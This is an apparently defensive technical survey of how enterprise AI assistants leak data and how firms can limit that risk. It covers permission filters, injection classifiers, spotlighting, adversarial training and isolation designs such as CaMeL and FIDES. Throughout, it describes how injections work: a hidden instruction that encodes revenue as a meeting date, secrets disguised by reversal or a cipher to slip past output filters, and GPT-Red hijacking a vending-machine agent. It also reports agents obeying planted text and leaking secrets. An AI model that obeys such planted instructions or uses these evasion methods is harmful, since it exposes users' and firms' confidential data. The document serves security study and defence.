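After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the policy with a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The same test on a message in Sent Items, where confidential mail is stored every day, would have revealed the fault before release.

A notice about the fault also appeared on an IT support dashboard of NHS England, which runs England's health service. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, cites the BBC's report that the processed emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient data was exposed. Microsoft told the BBC that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorized to see, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected content even for users with permission to view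 it.

By Microsoft's account, the fault showed users nothing they were not already allowed to read. But during those weeks, the company was relying on a protection that did not work. A company that writes such a policy has decided that a user's permission to read a message is not enough reason to let the assistant use it. It may worry that planted text will make the assistant misuse the message, or that the assistant will put the content in a draft to someone else.

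### Service accounts and delegated access

How much data a fault can expose depends on whose identity the platform uses to fetch it. With strict delegated access, the platform passes the user's own sign-in to the source system, which determines what to return. With a service account, the platform must filter the data itself.

| | Delegated access | Service account |
|---|---|---|
| What decides on each document | The source system, from Dana's sign-in | The platform, often from a copied access list |
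| What Dana could get if the platform's own check fails | Her 40,000 documents | Up to 2 million documents |
| What a stolen credential opens | What Dana may open | Everything the account may read |
| Search across one shared index | Hard to provide | Easy to provide |
| Work while no user is signed in | Hard to provide | Easy to provide |

A forgotten permission check therefore exposes up to fifty times as much data when the assistant acts under the service account. The BigQuery table that a user could read through Gemini Enterprise without permission fits this pattern.

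Large products combine the two, using a service account to fill the index and a filter on each search. To Dana, this looks like delegated access, since she gets only documents she is allowed to open. But the platform checks her permissions instead of SharePoint, and its copy of the access lists may be out of date. A company that asks its vendor whether the assistant "respects permissions" should also ask which system checks them at the time of the search.

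Filtering search results does not limit what the assistant's tools can access. Arceo and Narsing point out that agents often call tools with their own credentials rather than the user's. Dana's firm could filter every document correctly and still have a customer-lookup tool that returns any record to anyone who asks, because the tool signs in to the database with its own account.

An agent with its own account can reveal information that the user isn't allowed to see. Suppose a team agent may read 100,000 documents, and Dana asks it a question. If it answers from everything it can read, its answer can draw on at least 60,000 documents that she may not open. The safe rule is to use only documents that both the agent and Dana may open. When the agent works without a user, there are no user permissions to check, so the company has to keep the agent's own permissions narrow or issue it credentials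 limited to one task.

### Filtering the search by permission

For retrieval to be safe, a document must be both relevant and permitted. Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested this rule in a May 2026 study.

The experiment used three invented groups, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each in a shared system. The groups' subjects overlapped somewhat. Each configuration was tested with 300 permitted queries and 300 probes in which a member of one group asked for another group's material. In 90 more probes, the person asking tried to trick the system, for example by impersonating someone with a different role.

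| | No permission filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for another group's documents that returned some | 98–100% | 0% |
| Probes with a trick in the query that returned some | 62–80% | 0% |
| Extra time per search | – | About 19 milliseconds |

The tricks failed because the filter doesn't use the model. It compares the user's identity with the tags on each document, and the wording of a query can't change either.

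Checking the user's identity with a sign-in server took about 14 of the 19 milliseconds. The model took between three and seven seconds to answer, so nobody would notice the difference. In some configurations a program on the user's side ran the loop of searches and model calls, and in others the server did. Neither arrangement leaked anything when the filter was on, but a tampered program on the user's side could call the unfiltered search. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds per answer. Arceo and Narsing expect that showing the text as it arrives would hide much of the wait.

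The study also measured how many useful results a platform loses by filtering after the search instead of during it. For a database that could filter only afterwards, recall (the share of the right passages that it returned) was 100% with 100 passages in the collection, 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. Dana would lose results in the same way. If the search picks 25 candidates from the whole firm and she is allowed to read 2% of the firm's documents, the chance that she can read none of the 25 is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. Real results would be better, because the documents she asks about are more likely to be ones she can open.

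The zero in the table depends on four assumptions:

- The sign-in system identifies each user's group correctly.
- Documents get their ownership tags when they enter the index, and the tags never change.
- The model may reveal anything in its context, so the platform must keep forbidden text out.
- The database applies the filters faithfully.

Given these assumptions, the absence of leaks follows almost by definition, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The assumption about models is suitably pessimistic. The one about tags fits three separate groups much better than an office, where people share and unshare files all day and change teams. Copilot's fault with confidential mail shows how the last assumption can fail, since the company had written the rule but the code skipped two folders. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the server,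 as CodeWall's agent nearly did at McKinsey.

These are reasons to test the filter often and keep its data fresh, but poor reasons to do without it, because the alternative leaked nearly every time in the same test.

### Checking everyone who will receive the answer

The ordinary filter checks whether Dana may read a document. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Position* (2025) that the platform should check everyone involved in the exchange.

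In one example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and drafts a note proposing May 7. Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong because the secret looks like a date, and sends it. A filter that scans outgoing text for confidential figures would miss it too.

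Alice's manager might honestly ask for the same figure in the same words, so Bhatt and colleagues base their rule on whether the person asking may have the answer. Let V be the set of people made up of the user and everyone who will receive the text. The platform may then use only

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(v, d) = permit for every v in V }

When V contains only Dana, this reduces to the ordinary rule. For a shared document, V includes everyone who can read that document. If a passage fails the test, the platform must ask the user for explicit consent. If the assistant sends messages without review, the platform must leave the passage out instead.

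Suppose Dana may read 40,000 documents and a colleague may read 30,000, with 12,000 in common. When Dana asks for a reply to this colleague, the assistant may use only the 12,000 that both may read, and must ignore 28,000 that it could use if she were asking for herself. Adding recipients can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and a message to all 1,000 staff could draw only on documents that everyone in the firm may read.

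The loss is smaller than the share of excluded documents (28,000 of 40,000) suggests, because people who write to each other about an order usually both have access to that order's file. The documents that matter are therefore more likely than average to be among the remaining 12,000. The rule also blocks things Dana would regret sending, such as a line from a confidential review of the colleague's team.

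The loss is severe in the supplier's case, because the supplier has no account at the firm and appears on almost no access list. The assistant could safely use little beyond the emails the two sides have exchanged and the contract they both signed. Yet much of Dana's job is telling outsiders things they cannot look up, such as when a payment will go out or how many parts the firm needs in March. She is entitled to pass on that information even though the supplier is not allowed to open the planning file it comes from. Access-control lists record who may open a document, but not which facts in it an employee may disclose in the course of business.

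Consent is meant to fill this gap, but how well it works depends on what Dana has to approve. If she sees only the finished draft, she is in Alice's position. If the platform requests her approval to use the project's revenue in a reply to Bob, the attack becomes obvious, because he asked only for a date. But a salesperson who writes fifty emails a day to outsiders might get as many requests and start approving them unread. A firm could reduce the number by listing in advance the kinds of fact that staff may send to suppliers, though someone would have to maintain that list.

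The rule also gives firms an incentive to overshare, because the more widely they share documents, the more the assistant can use in group messages. If HR has misfiled the salary list in a folder open to everyone, the list passes the check for every colleague. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong or change over time and leave both problems to future work.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a participant. In EchoLeak the victim asked a question for private use, so V contained one person, and the data left through an image request to a server that was on no recipient list. The participant rule would have allowed every document. It would have blocked the theft only if the platform had also counted the email's sender as a participant, as a strict reading might require. But then Dana could ask almost nothing about an outside email, because the assistant would have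 to answer only from what the sender may read.

#### Knowledge in the model itself

Filtering the search doesn't affect what a model has learned in training. Some firms fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own documents. Bhatt and colleagues require that such a model be available only to users who may read every document used in that extra training. Dana could use a model trained on all of her documents, but her colleague could not. Both could use a model trained on the 12,000 documents they share. A firm therefore has to choose between training a model on more documents and letting more people use it.

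Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data. For retrieval, the paper argues for the participant rule on principle but does not measure how much it reduces the assistant's usefulness, which is the main thing a company would want to know.

### Letting a model decide who may see what

All these rules rely on lists, which are tedious to maintain. A language model could instead use a description of each job to decide whether a person in that job should get an answer to a question. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. A model checks the question against the user's role, a second check compares the answer with the retrieved text, and the first model then checks whether the answer suits the role.

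Lacking public company data, Lorenzo and colleagues tested it on the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where each type of character may use only certain spells. The collection held 603 spell descriptions. Of the 389 test questions, 261 were ones the system was supposed to block, and it was supposed to allow the other 128. They tried four small open models that a company could run on its own computers, and compared each with a fixed rule that matched the user's role against the tags on each spell.

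The best model made the right decision 85% of the time, against 91% for the fixed rule. The published precision and recall imply that the model let through roughly 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and the fixed rule roughly 5. Both wrongly blocked about a quarter of the permitted ones. The model's extra mistakes were therefore mostly leaks, which are more serious than wrongly blocked questions.

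The test also put the fixed rule at a disadvantage. Some of the rule's failures happened because the model that wrote the answers had already been trained on the game's public rules and could answer without looking them up. A model couldn't do this with a private firm's contracts unless the firm had trained it on them. Other failures happened because the search didn't find the right spell.

Larger models would probably do better than those of 2025, and Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may be too wide where even rare leaks are unacceptable. They did not measure the delay from running several checks in a row. Better average accuracy would still not protect data the way the Red Hat filter does. Their questions came from a fixed test set, but an employee who wants the salary list can keep rephrasing. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, the chance of at least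 one success in 20 attempts would be about 85%. Unlike a comparison of two identity tags, a model that reads the request can also be manipulated by its wording.

A model can still help where no access list exists or where the list is probably wrong. It could flag a salary sheet in a public folder for a person to review, or hold back a passage that the list allows but that looks out of place. If code first removes everything the user may not read and the model can only remove more, the model's mistakes can deprive the user of useful answers but can't expose forbidden documents. A model that could also grant access might expose those documents by mistake.

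### What a correct permission check still allows

Suppose the firm has cleaned up its sharing links, so Dana can open 10,000 documents instead of 40,000. Suppose also that the platform uses her identity for every search and tool, the access lists are current and the code has no faults. The supplier's email can still bring the customer's price into the context, because Dana is allowed to read that price.

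The zero leaks in the Red Hat study do not cover indirect injection. In those 90 probes, the attacker asked for documents belonging to another group, and the filter could block the request because the attacker had no right to them. With indirect injection, the person asking is Dana, who has a right to the documents, so the filter does not block the request.

The same limit applies to records that Dana is allowed to change. Cleaning up access reduces what a planted instruction can reach, in this example by three-quarters, but cannot reduce that to zero because a salesperson needs to read customer records to do her job.

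## Detecting and resisting injected instructions

Besides limiting what the supplier's email can reach, the firm can make the assistant less likely to obey it. The firm can screen incoming text with a classifier, mark outside text so that the model can recognize it, and choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore instructions from the wrong source. None of these measures eliminates the risk.

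### Screening text with a classifier

An injection classifier is a program, often a small language model, that estimates how likely a passage is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the platform can drop the passage, warn the user or stop the request.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes one check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions. Many of Anthropic's products inspect the results of searches and other tools before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, an assistant for programmers, another classifier blocks requested actions that look dangerous. At Dana's firm, a check on actions could stop a message with a customer's prices from going to an outside address, even if the email that prompted it looked innocent. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. But both may fail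 on the same attack, because an email that makes a theft look like routine business can make the resulting action look routine too.

A separate check can catch instructions that the assistant itself misses. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a fake secret and a rule against disclosing it, then asked it to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret elsewhere. The tools recorded what the agent tried to do without carrying it out. When the instruction was openly worded, GPT-4o ignored it in all 200 trials. When the page presented the same transfer as a routine technical step, GPT-4o obeyed in 40% of trials, and in every trial with the two most effective wordings. Rahman and Kim then used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, only to look for such instructions. It flagged all 80 of the pages with planted instructions that it checked, and none of the clean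 ones.

Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because they told the detector which behavior to look for. The models were also old by the time the study appeared in August 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and the other four are small open models from about the same time. A classifier in a product has to recognize attacks that nobody has described to it. Microsoft's classifier let through the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails, which read like ordinary office mail.

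A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate email. Suppose a company receives 50,000 emails a day, one of which contains an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails will probably catch the attack, but it will also flag about 500 legitimate emails. An employee reviewing the flagged emails would find one real attack in roughly 500 messages and would soon stop looking closely.

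Filters that search outgoing text for confidential data have a similar weakness. Rahman and Kim built one that blocked their secret whenever it appeared in a message to an outside address. When the planted instructions had the model disguise the secret, for example by reversing it, half of the attempts got through. An improved filter that could undo five kinds of disguise stopped all five, but a simple substitution cipher that it could not undo got through every time.

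### Marking text from outside

The platform can identify which passages came from a search, even if the model fails to. Spotlighting, a technique that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, marks those passages in the text itself. The platform can put markers around a retrieved passage, insert a special character between all its words, or encode the whole passage. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. In a long email, markers at the start and end may be far from an injected instruction, so inserting a character between the words has the advantage of marking the whole text. Encoded text looks least like a request, but only a capable model can read it reliably.

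The platform marks the supplier's email whatever it contains, so marking does not depend on suspicious wording. The platform needs markers that an attacker cannot guess, because otherwise the attacker could put a false end marker in the email. Microsoft's researchers reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, but they tested it on a fixed set of attacks.

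Marking text helps only if the model acts on the mark, and experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Edelman and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will. Models often went by style or formatting when these conflicted with the label. Rahman and Kim tested a related method on a small Llama model from 2024, feeding it the web page through a separate channel for outside data. The agent leaked the secret in 38.8% of trials with the channel and 21.2% without it. Two runs of an identical setup had differed by 13 points, which is not much smaller than this gap, so the channel may not have increased leaks, but the test gives no sign that it helped.

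Even a model that always respected the mark would ignore the firm's own written policies as well as the supplier's instructions, because both arrive through the search. It could also still repeat false information.

A company can also add a rule about confidential data to the system prompt, which is easy but fragile. A general rule against disclosure made little difference in Rahman and Kim's trials on the reworded pages, where GPT-4o leaked the secret 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it. With a longer rule that listed forbidden actions and covered disclosure "in any form", there were no leaks in 120 trials. When Rahman and Kim kept the list but removed those three words, the rate rose to 48.8%.

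### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions and reward it for finishing the user's task without obeying them. This model has more information than a classifier that reads only the email, because its context also includes Dana's question and the rest of the conversation. But nobody can list which instructions it has learned to ignore.

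Rahman and Kim's test of SecAlign, a published training method, shows how narrowly a model can learn to resist injections. The model without SecAlign training obeyed a crude, well-known kind of injection in all 20 trials, while the SecAlign version obeyed it in none. On the reworded pages, however, the SecAlign version leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials. SecAlign's developers had trained it for text tasks, not for an agent with tools, so the leaks show a failure to carry over to a new setting rather than a failure at its original task.

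OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much stronger opponent, an internal model built to attack other models. In each training scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of content, such as an email body or part of a file. It earns a reward when its text makes a defending model misbehave, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

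The training worked well against the attacks it covered. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a forged-reasoning attack that succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of general ability. But GPT-Red also produced the training material, and the 0.05% figure covers direct injections, whereas the supplier's email would be an indirect one. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeeded in OpenAI's tests.

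A larger model is not necessarily more resistant to injected instructions. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could search both a company knowledge base and the web, and tried many variants of one attack on it, once each. The success rate ranged from 72.4% with Grok 4 to zero with several models, including OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano. Llama 4 Maverick and Hermes 4 both have about 400 billion parameters, but the attack succeeded 10.1% of the time with the first and 0.1% with the second. Some factor other than size, most likely training, explains the difference.

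### Why AgentDojo now says little

AgentDojo, a test suite from 2024, gives an agent ordinary office tasks and plants instructions in the data the agent has to read. It measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks it resists. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, first posted in May, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) used AgentDojo's Slack tests, combining 21 user tasks with five attack goals to produce 105 attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 each resisted all 105, even with no security policy in force.

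The surrounding software may have helped. Zhou and colleagues ran the models inside two research systems, and one of them, CaMeL, separates planning from outside data even with its policies off. A perfect score on 105 attacks also doesn't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A model that failed 2.8% of the time would still pass 105 independent tests about 5% of the time, and at that rate an attacker who can send thousands of emails could succeed many times.

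The larger problem is that AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed and have been public for two years. Developers have had time to train against similar attacks, while a real attacker can write different ones, as GPT-Red did. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke nearly every model it was tested on, up to and including GPT-5.5, which is newer than the GPT-5.4 that had a perfect score on AgentDojo. AgentDojo can still identify a very weak model but can't rank good ones.

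### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Once a company installs a defense, attackers can study it and adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defenses, including spotlighting, classifiers and specially trained models. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

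Attackers can adapt a working attack with little effort, which gives them a large advantage over those starting from nothing. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one effective attack. The paraphrases' success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%, and an attacker who picked three of the five at random would have had a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new approach was much harder, and all 13 new ideas failed across 130 trials.

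Automation may remove much of that difficulty. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers in a copy of an arena from an earlier public study, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, and the humans succeeded in 13%. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practiced on a close simulation, then used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

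A finished product may be harder to attack than the model inside it. Rahman and Kim tried four of their planted pages on ChatGPT, and none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret. They could not tell whether a classifier, a different model or something else had stopped the attacks. They also did not adapt the pages to ChatGPT, and with only 48 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

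### Success rates in late 2026

The most useful public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs open competitions in which people try to make leading models obey planted instructions. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan built its benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from past competitions because they worked on many models. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments.

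Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

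With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on this benchmark, which implies a rate no higher than Opus 5's.

These figures may understate how well the finished Claude products resist injection, because Gray Swan tested the models without their special protections against it. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Models that took part in the competitions tend to score worse, because some of the attacks were tailored to them. The set of attacks is also fixed, so a determined attacker who focused on Opus 5 could probably exceed 2%.

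OpenAI reports a much larger improvement than Gray Swan's test shows. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, the company says, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as its best model from four months earlier. On Gray Swan's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was less than one percentage point better than GPT-5.5. Both results can be true if training against GPT-Red taught the model to resist GPT-Red's style of attack more than the styles people use. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several of its own tests of indirect injection, so the improvement is not confined to direct attacks. But a buyer should give more weight to the outside test.

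The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an older comparison that includes Google and uses a harder set of attacks. Attack success rates against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. That benchmark also came from Gray Swan, but the attacks and the number of attempts differed, so the fall from 92% to 20% does not measure progress exactly.

A model's resistance also depends on what it is doing. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, so they stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would have succeeded. By June, adaptive attacks on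 programming tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). These settings all differ somewhat from an assistant that searches a company's mail, so Dana's firm cannot treat any of these percentages as its own risk.

New models can also resist some attacks less well than older ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 card as reporting regressions in jailbreak resistance, which the company then partly corrected. Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, but a firm that switches models should test for injection again instead of assuming the newer one is safer.

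### What many attempts add up to

A small success rate can still be dangerous because attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to more than 99.99%. An attacker could make 1,000 attempts by sending one email to each staff member at Dana's firm, if each recipient's assistant retrieved it.

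Real attempts are not independent, and the published tests show how far off the formula can be:

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
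| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.99% |

The observed rates are lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always works in 1% of situations and never in the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it 1,000 times in the same situation doesn't raise its chance of success. Sending the same email to 1,000 people is partly like this, because the same model and classifier process every copy. Wording that fails against both will fail in most of the mailboxes, while wording that succeeds may do so in hundreds.

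Attackers who learn from failed attempts, however, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. With Rahman and Kim's paraphrases, three independent tries at 52% would have given an 89% chance of success, but the attacker's chance was 96% because the attacker never repeated a wording that had failed. GPT-Red goes further by using each failure to write a better attempt. Defenders learn as well, and a company that notices the first ten attempts can block the next 990. The formula therefore gives reason to distrust small percentages but doesn't forecast the risk to a particular firm.

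### Is lowering the odds enough?

Some researchers hold that only guarantees enforced in code are adequate. Rahman and Kim argue that the model doing the work should not also do the checking, because an attacker can keep rewording the planted text. They prefer checks that never read that text, such as a fixed list of permitted destinations. Zhou and colleagues add that a rule enforced in code catches every violation of the policy it expresses, whatever the attacker writes.

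To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already compromised part of the system. They changed their software so that whichever part of the agent read a planted instruction received it as its task. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded when policies were enforced in code. However, the policies also blocked legitimate work. Under attack, Opus 4.7 completed 351 of 735 tasks with the policies and 523 without them. The guarantee covers only what the policies specify.

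OpenAI takes the other position, that layered defenses that keep improving can make attacks rare and expensive enough to manage. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that the company considers firm guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic about reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the company's plan to find attacks before criminals use them. In one case, its automated attacker wrote an email that made a browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. After an update, the agent noticed the planted instruction and asked the user what to do.

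This position is stronger than the repeated-attempts formula suggests, because failed attempts can reveal an attacker. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the defender, who then blocks the attacker permanently. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding before being caught. If better training lowers the rate to 0.2%, that chance falls to 17%. With no monitoring, the attacker eventually succeeds at either rate.

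But the calculation assumes that the defender can see the failures. GPT-Red made its mistakes on a simulated vending machine, and before disclosing ReLeak, Cato's researchers had AI agents test prompts against Copilot. An attacker who buys a subscription to the same assistant can practice in a separate account, where Dana's firm can't see the failed attempts. The vendor could notice them, so much of the case for layered defenses depends on how closely vendors watch for this kind of practice.

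The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can enforce rules in code for some actions and rely for others on defenses that only make attacks less likely to succeed. Kim and colleagues also argue that defenses for single components cannot secure an agent by themselves. For Dana's firm, a 2% chance that a planted email corrupts a summary may be tolerable, because she can check the summary against her mail. The same chance that the email changes the bank account to which the firm sends payments is not tolerable, so the firm has good reason to use a fixed rule there despite its drawbacks.

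## Isolation designs that restrict what untrusted text can influence

A fixed rule for payments holds only if something other than the model enforces it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies this idea to everything an agent does. It treats the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats a program a user has just downloaded. The model may propose any action, but separate, ordinary code checks each proposal against a written policy, then carries it out or refuses it.

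Designers who use isolation assume that the supplier's email will sometimes fool the model, and they try to limit the harm a fooled model can do. The email's wording can't establish who authorized an action, so the code needs a record of where each piece of text came from and who may see it. Information-flow control attaches these records to the data as labels and enforces rules about where the data may go and what it may influence.

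### Integrity and confidentiality

An integrity label records whether the company trusts a piece of data to steer actions, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The supplier's email has low integrity but holds nothing the supplier does not already know. A salary list has high integrity because only HR edits it, but outsiders should never see it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define both labels exactly. Integrity is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When software combines x and y, for example in one prompt, the result takes the stricter label of each kind:

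x and y together are trusted only if x is trusted and y is trusted

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same Microsoft group, build two rules on these labels:

- **Trusted action:** the platform makes a tool call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data alone.
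- **Permitted flow:** the platform sends data only if recipients ⊆ readers(data).

Trusted action protects integrity, so it suits payments and changes to records. Permitted flow protects confidentiality. It resembles the participant rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed, but the code applies it when data is about to leave rather than during the search. A planted email can still influence the model under permitted flow, but, as Costa and colleagues note, the policy limits what the attacker can gain from it.

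Confidential data also needs protection when nobody has planted an instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), an outsider created a shared page with a blank section for the assistant to fill in, and the assistant wrote private facts there as if this were ordinary teamwork. In another attack, the outsider listed real and invented records together and asked the assistant to clean up the list, and the assistant revealed which records were real by refusing to delete them. Three such attacks extracted between 43.8 and 75.6% of the protected items from an assistant whose prompt contained a careful procedure for obtaining consent. The paper's defense, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every write or share outside the conversation. It reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with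 75.9% under the best alternative. FlowSeal still relies on a model for one step, comparing the proposed text with the protected records.

### Willison's two-model pattern

Most later designs derive from the one Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A "privileged" model takes requests from the user and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

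Suppose Dana asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2, and Dana reads a summary that was never part of the privileged model's input.

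The pattern treats the user's words, the privileged model and the controller as trusted. It has no formal labels and does not check individual tool calls. Its one rule is that the privileged model may not read the quarantined model's output, except for answers from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint", which the controller can verify. If the programmers follow this rule, outside text cannot determine which tools run.

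Willison took no measurements and called his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake can let outside text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model can also write a summary that persuades Dana to copy data to a website herself.

### CaMeL

A Google DeepMind researcher might have raised a more damaging objection with Willison by using a simple request as an example: "Send Bob the document he asked for, to the address in the meeting notes."

 

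That request is the main example in DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which introduced CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains the example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and accepts that it exposes a flaw in his pattern. The quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there without having read a planted instruction.

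CaMeL fixes this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any data. A special interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each variable. These tags record the data's source and who may read it. A variable derived from another inherits its tags, so an address that the quarantined model extracted from an email is as untrusted as the email.

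The interpreter checks the policy at each tool call. A policy might always allow reading mail, but allow sending only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user. CaMeL treats the user's request, the program written from it, the interpreter and the policy as trusted. If a small quarantined model runs on the company's own computers, the supplier of the privileged model never sees the mail.

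DeepMind's researchers describe strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but write that prompt injection is "not fully solved". The guarantees depend on users writing and maintaining policies, and enforcing those policies greatly reduced the number of tasks completed when Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 21 user tasks in AgentDojo's Slack tests with four recent models. The models completed 13 to 17 tasks with the policies off, which leaves roughly Willison's pattern, and 4 to 6 with them on.

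### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, also uses a quarantined model, but its planning model can react to what it finds. Code compares each tool result's label with the label of the planner's context. If adding the result would make the context less trusted or narrow its set of readers, FIDES stores the result under a name. Otherwise, the planner sees it directly.

The planner can do three things with a hidden result. It can pass the result to another tool by name. It can query the quarantined model about the result and require an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The answer remains untrusted, but its label also records its form, and a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer because it leaves almost no room for an instruction. Or the planner can load the result into its context, and the whole context then takes on the result's label.

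Before every tool call, code checks the labels against the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules. FIDES treats the user, the system prompt, and the tools' descriptions and code as trusted, so it does not protect against a malicious tool. Its formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that labelled secrets cannot flow directly to a place where outsiders may read them. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider could infer from the choice or order of tool calls.

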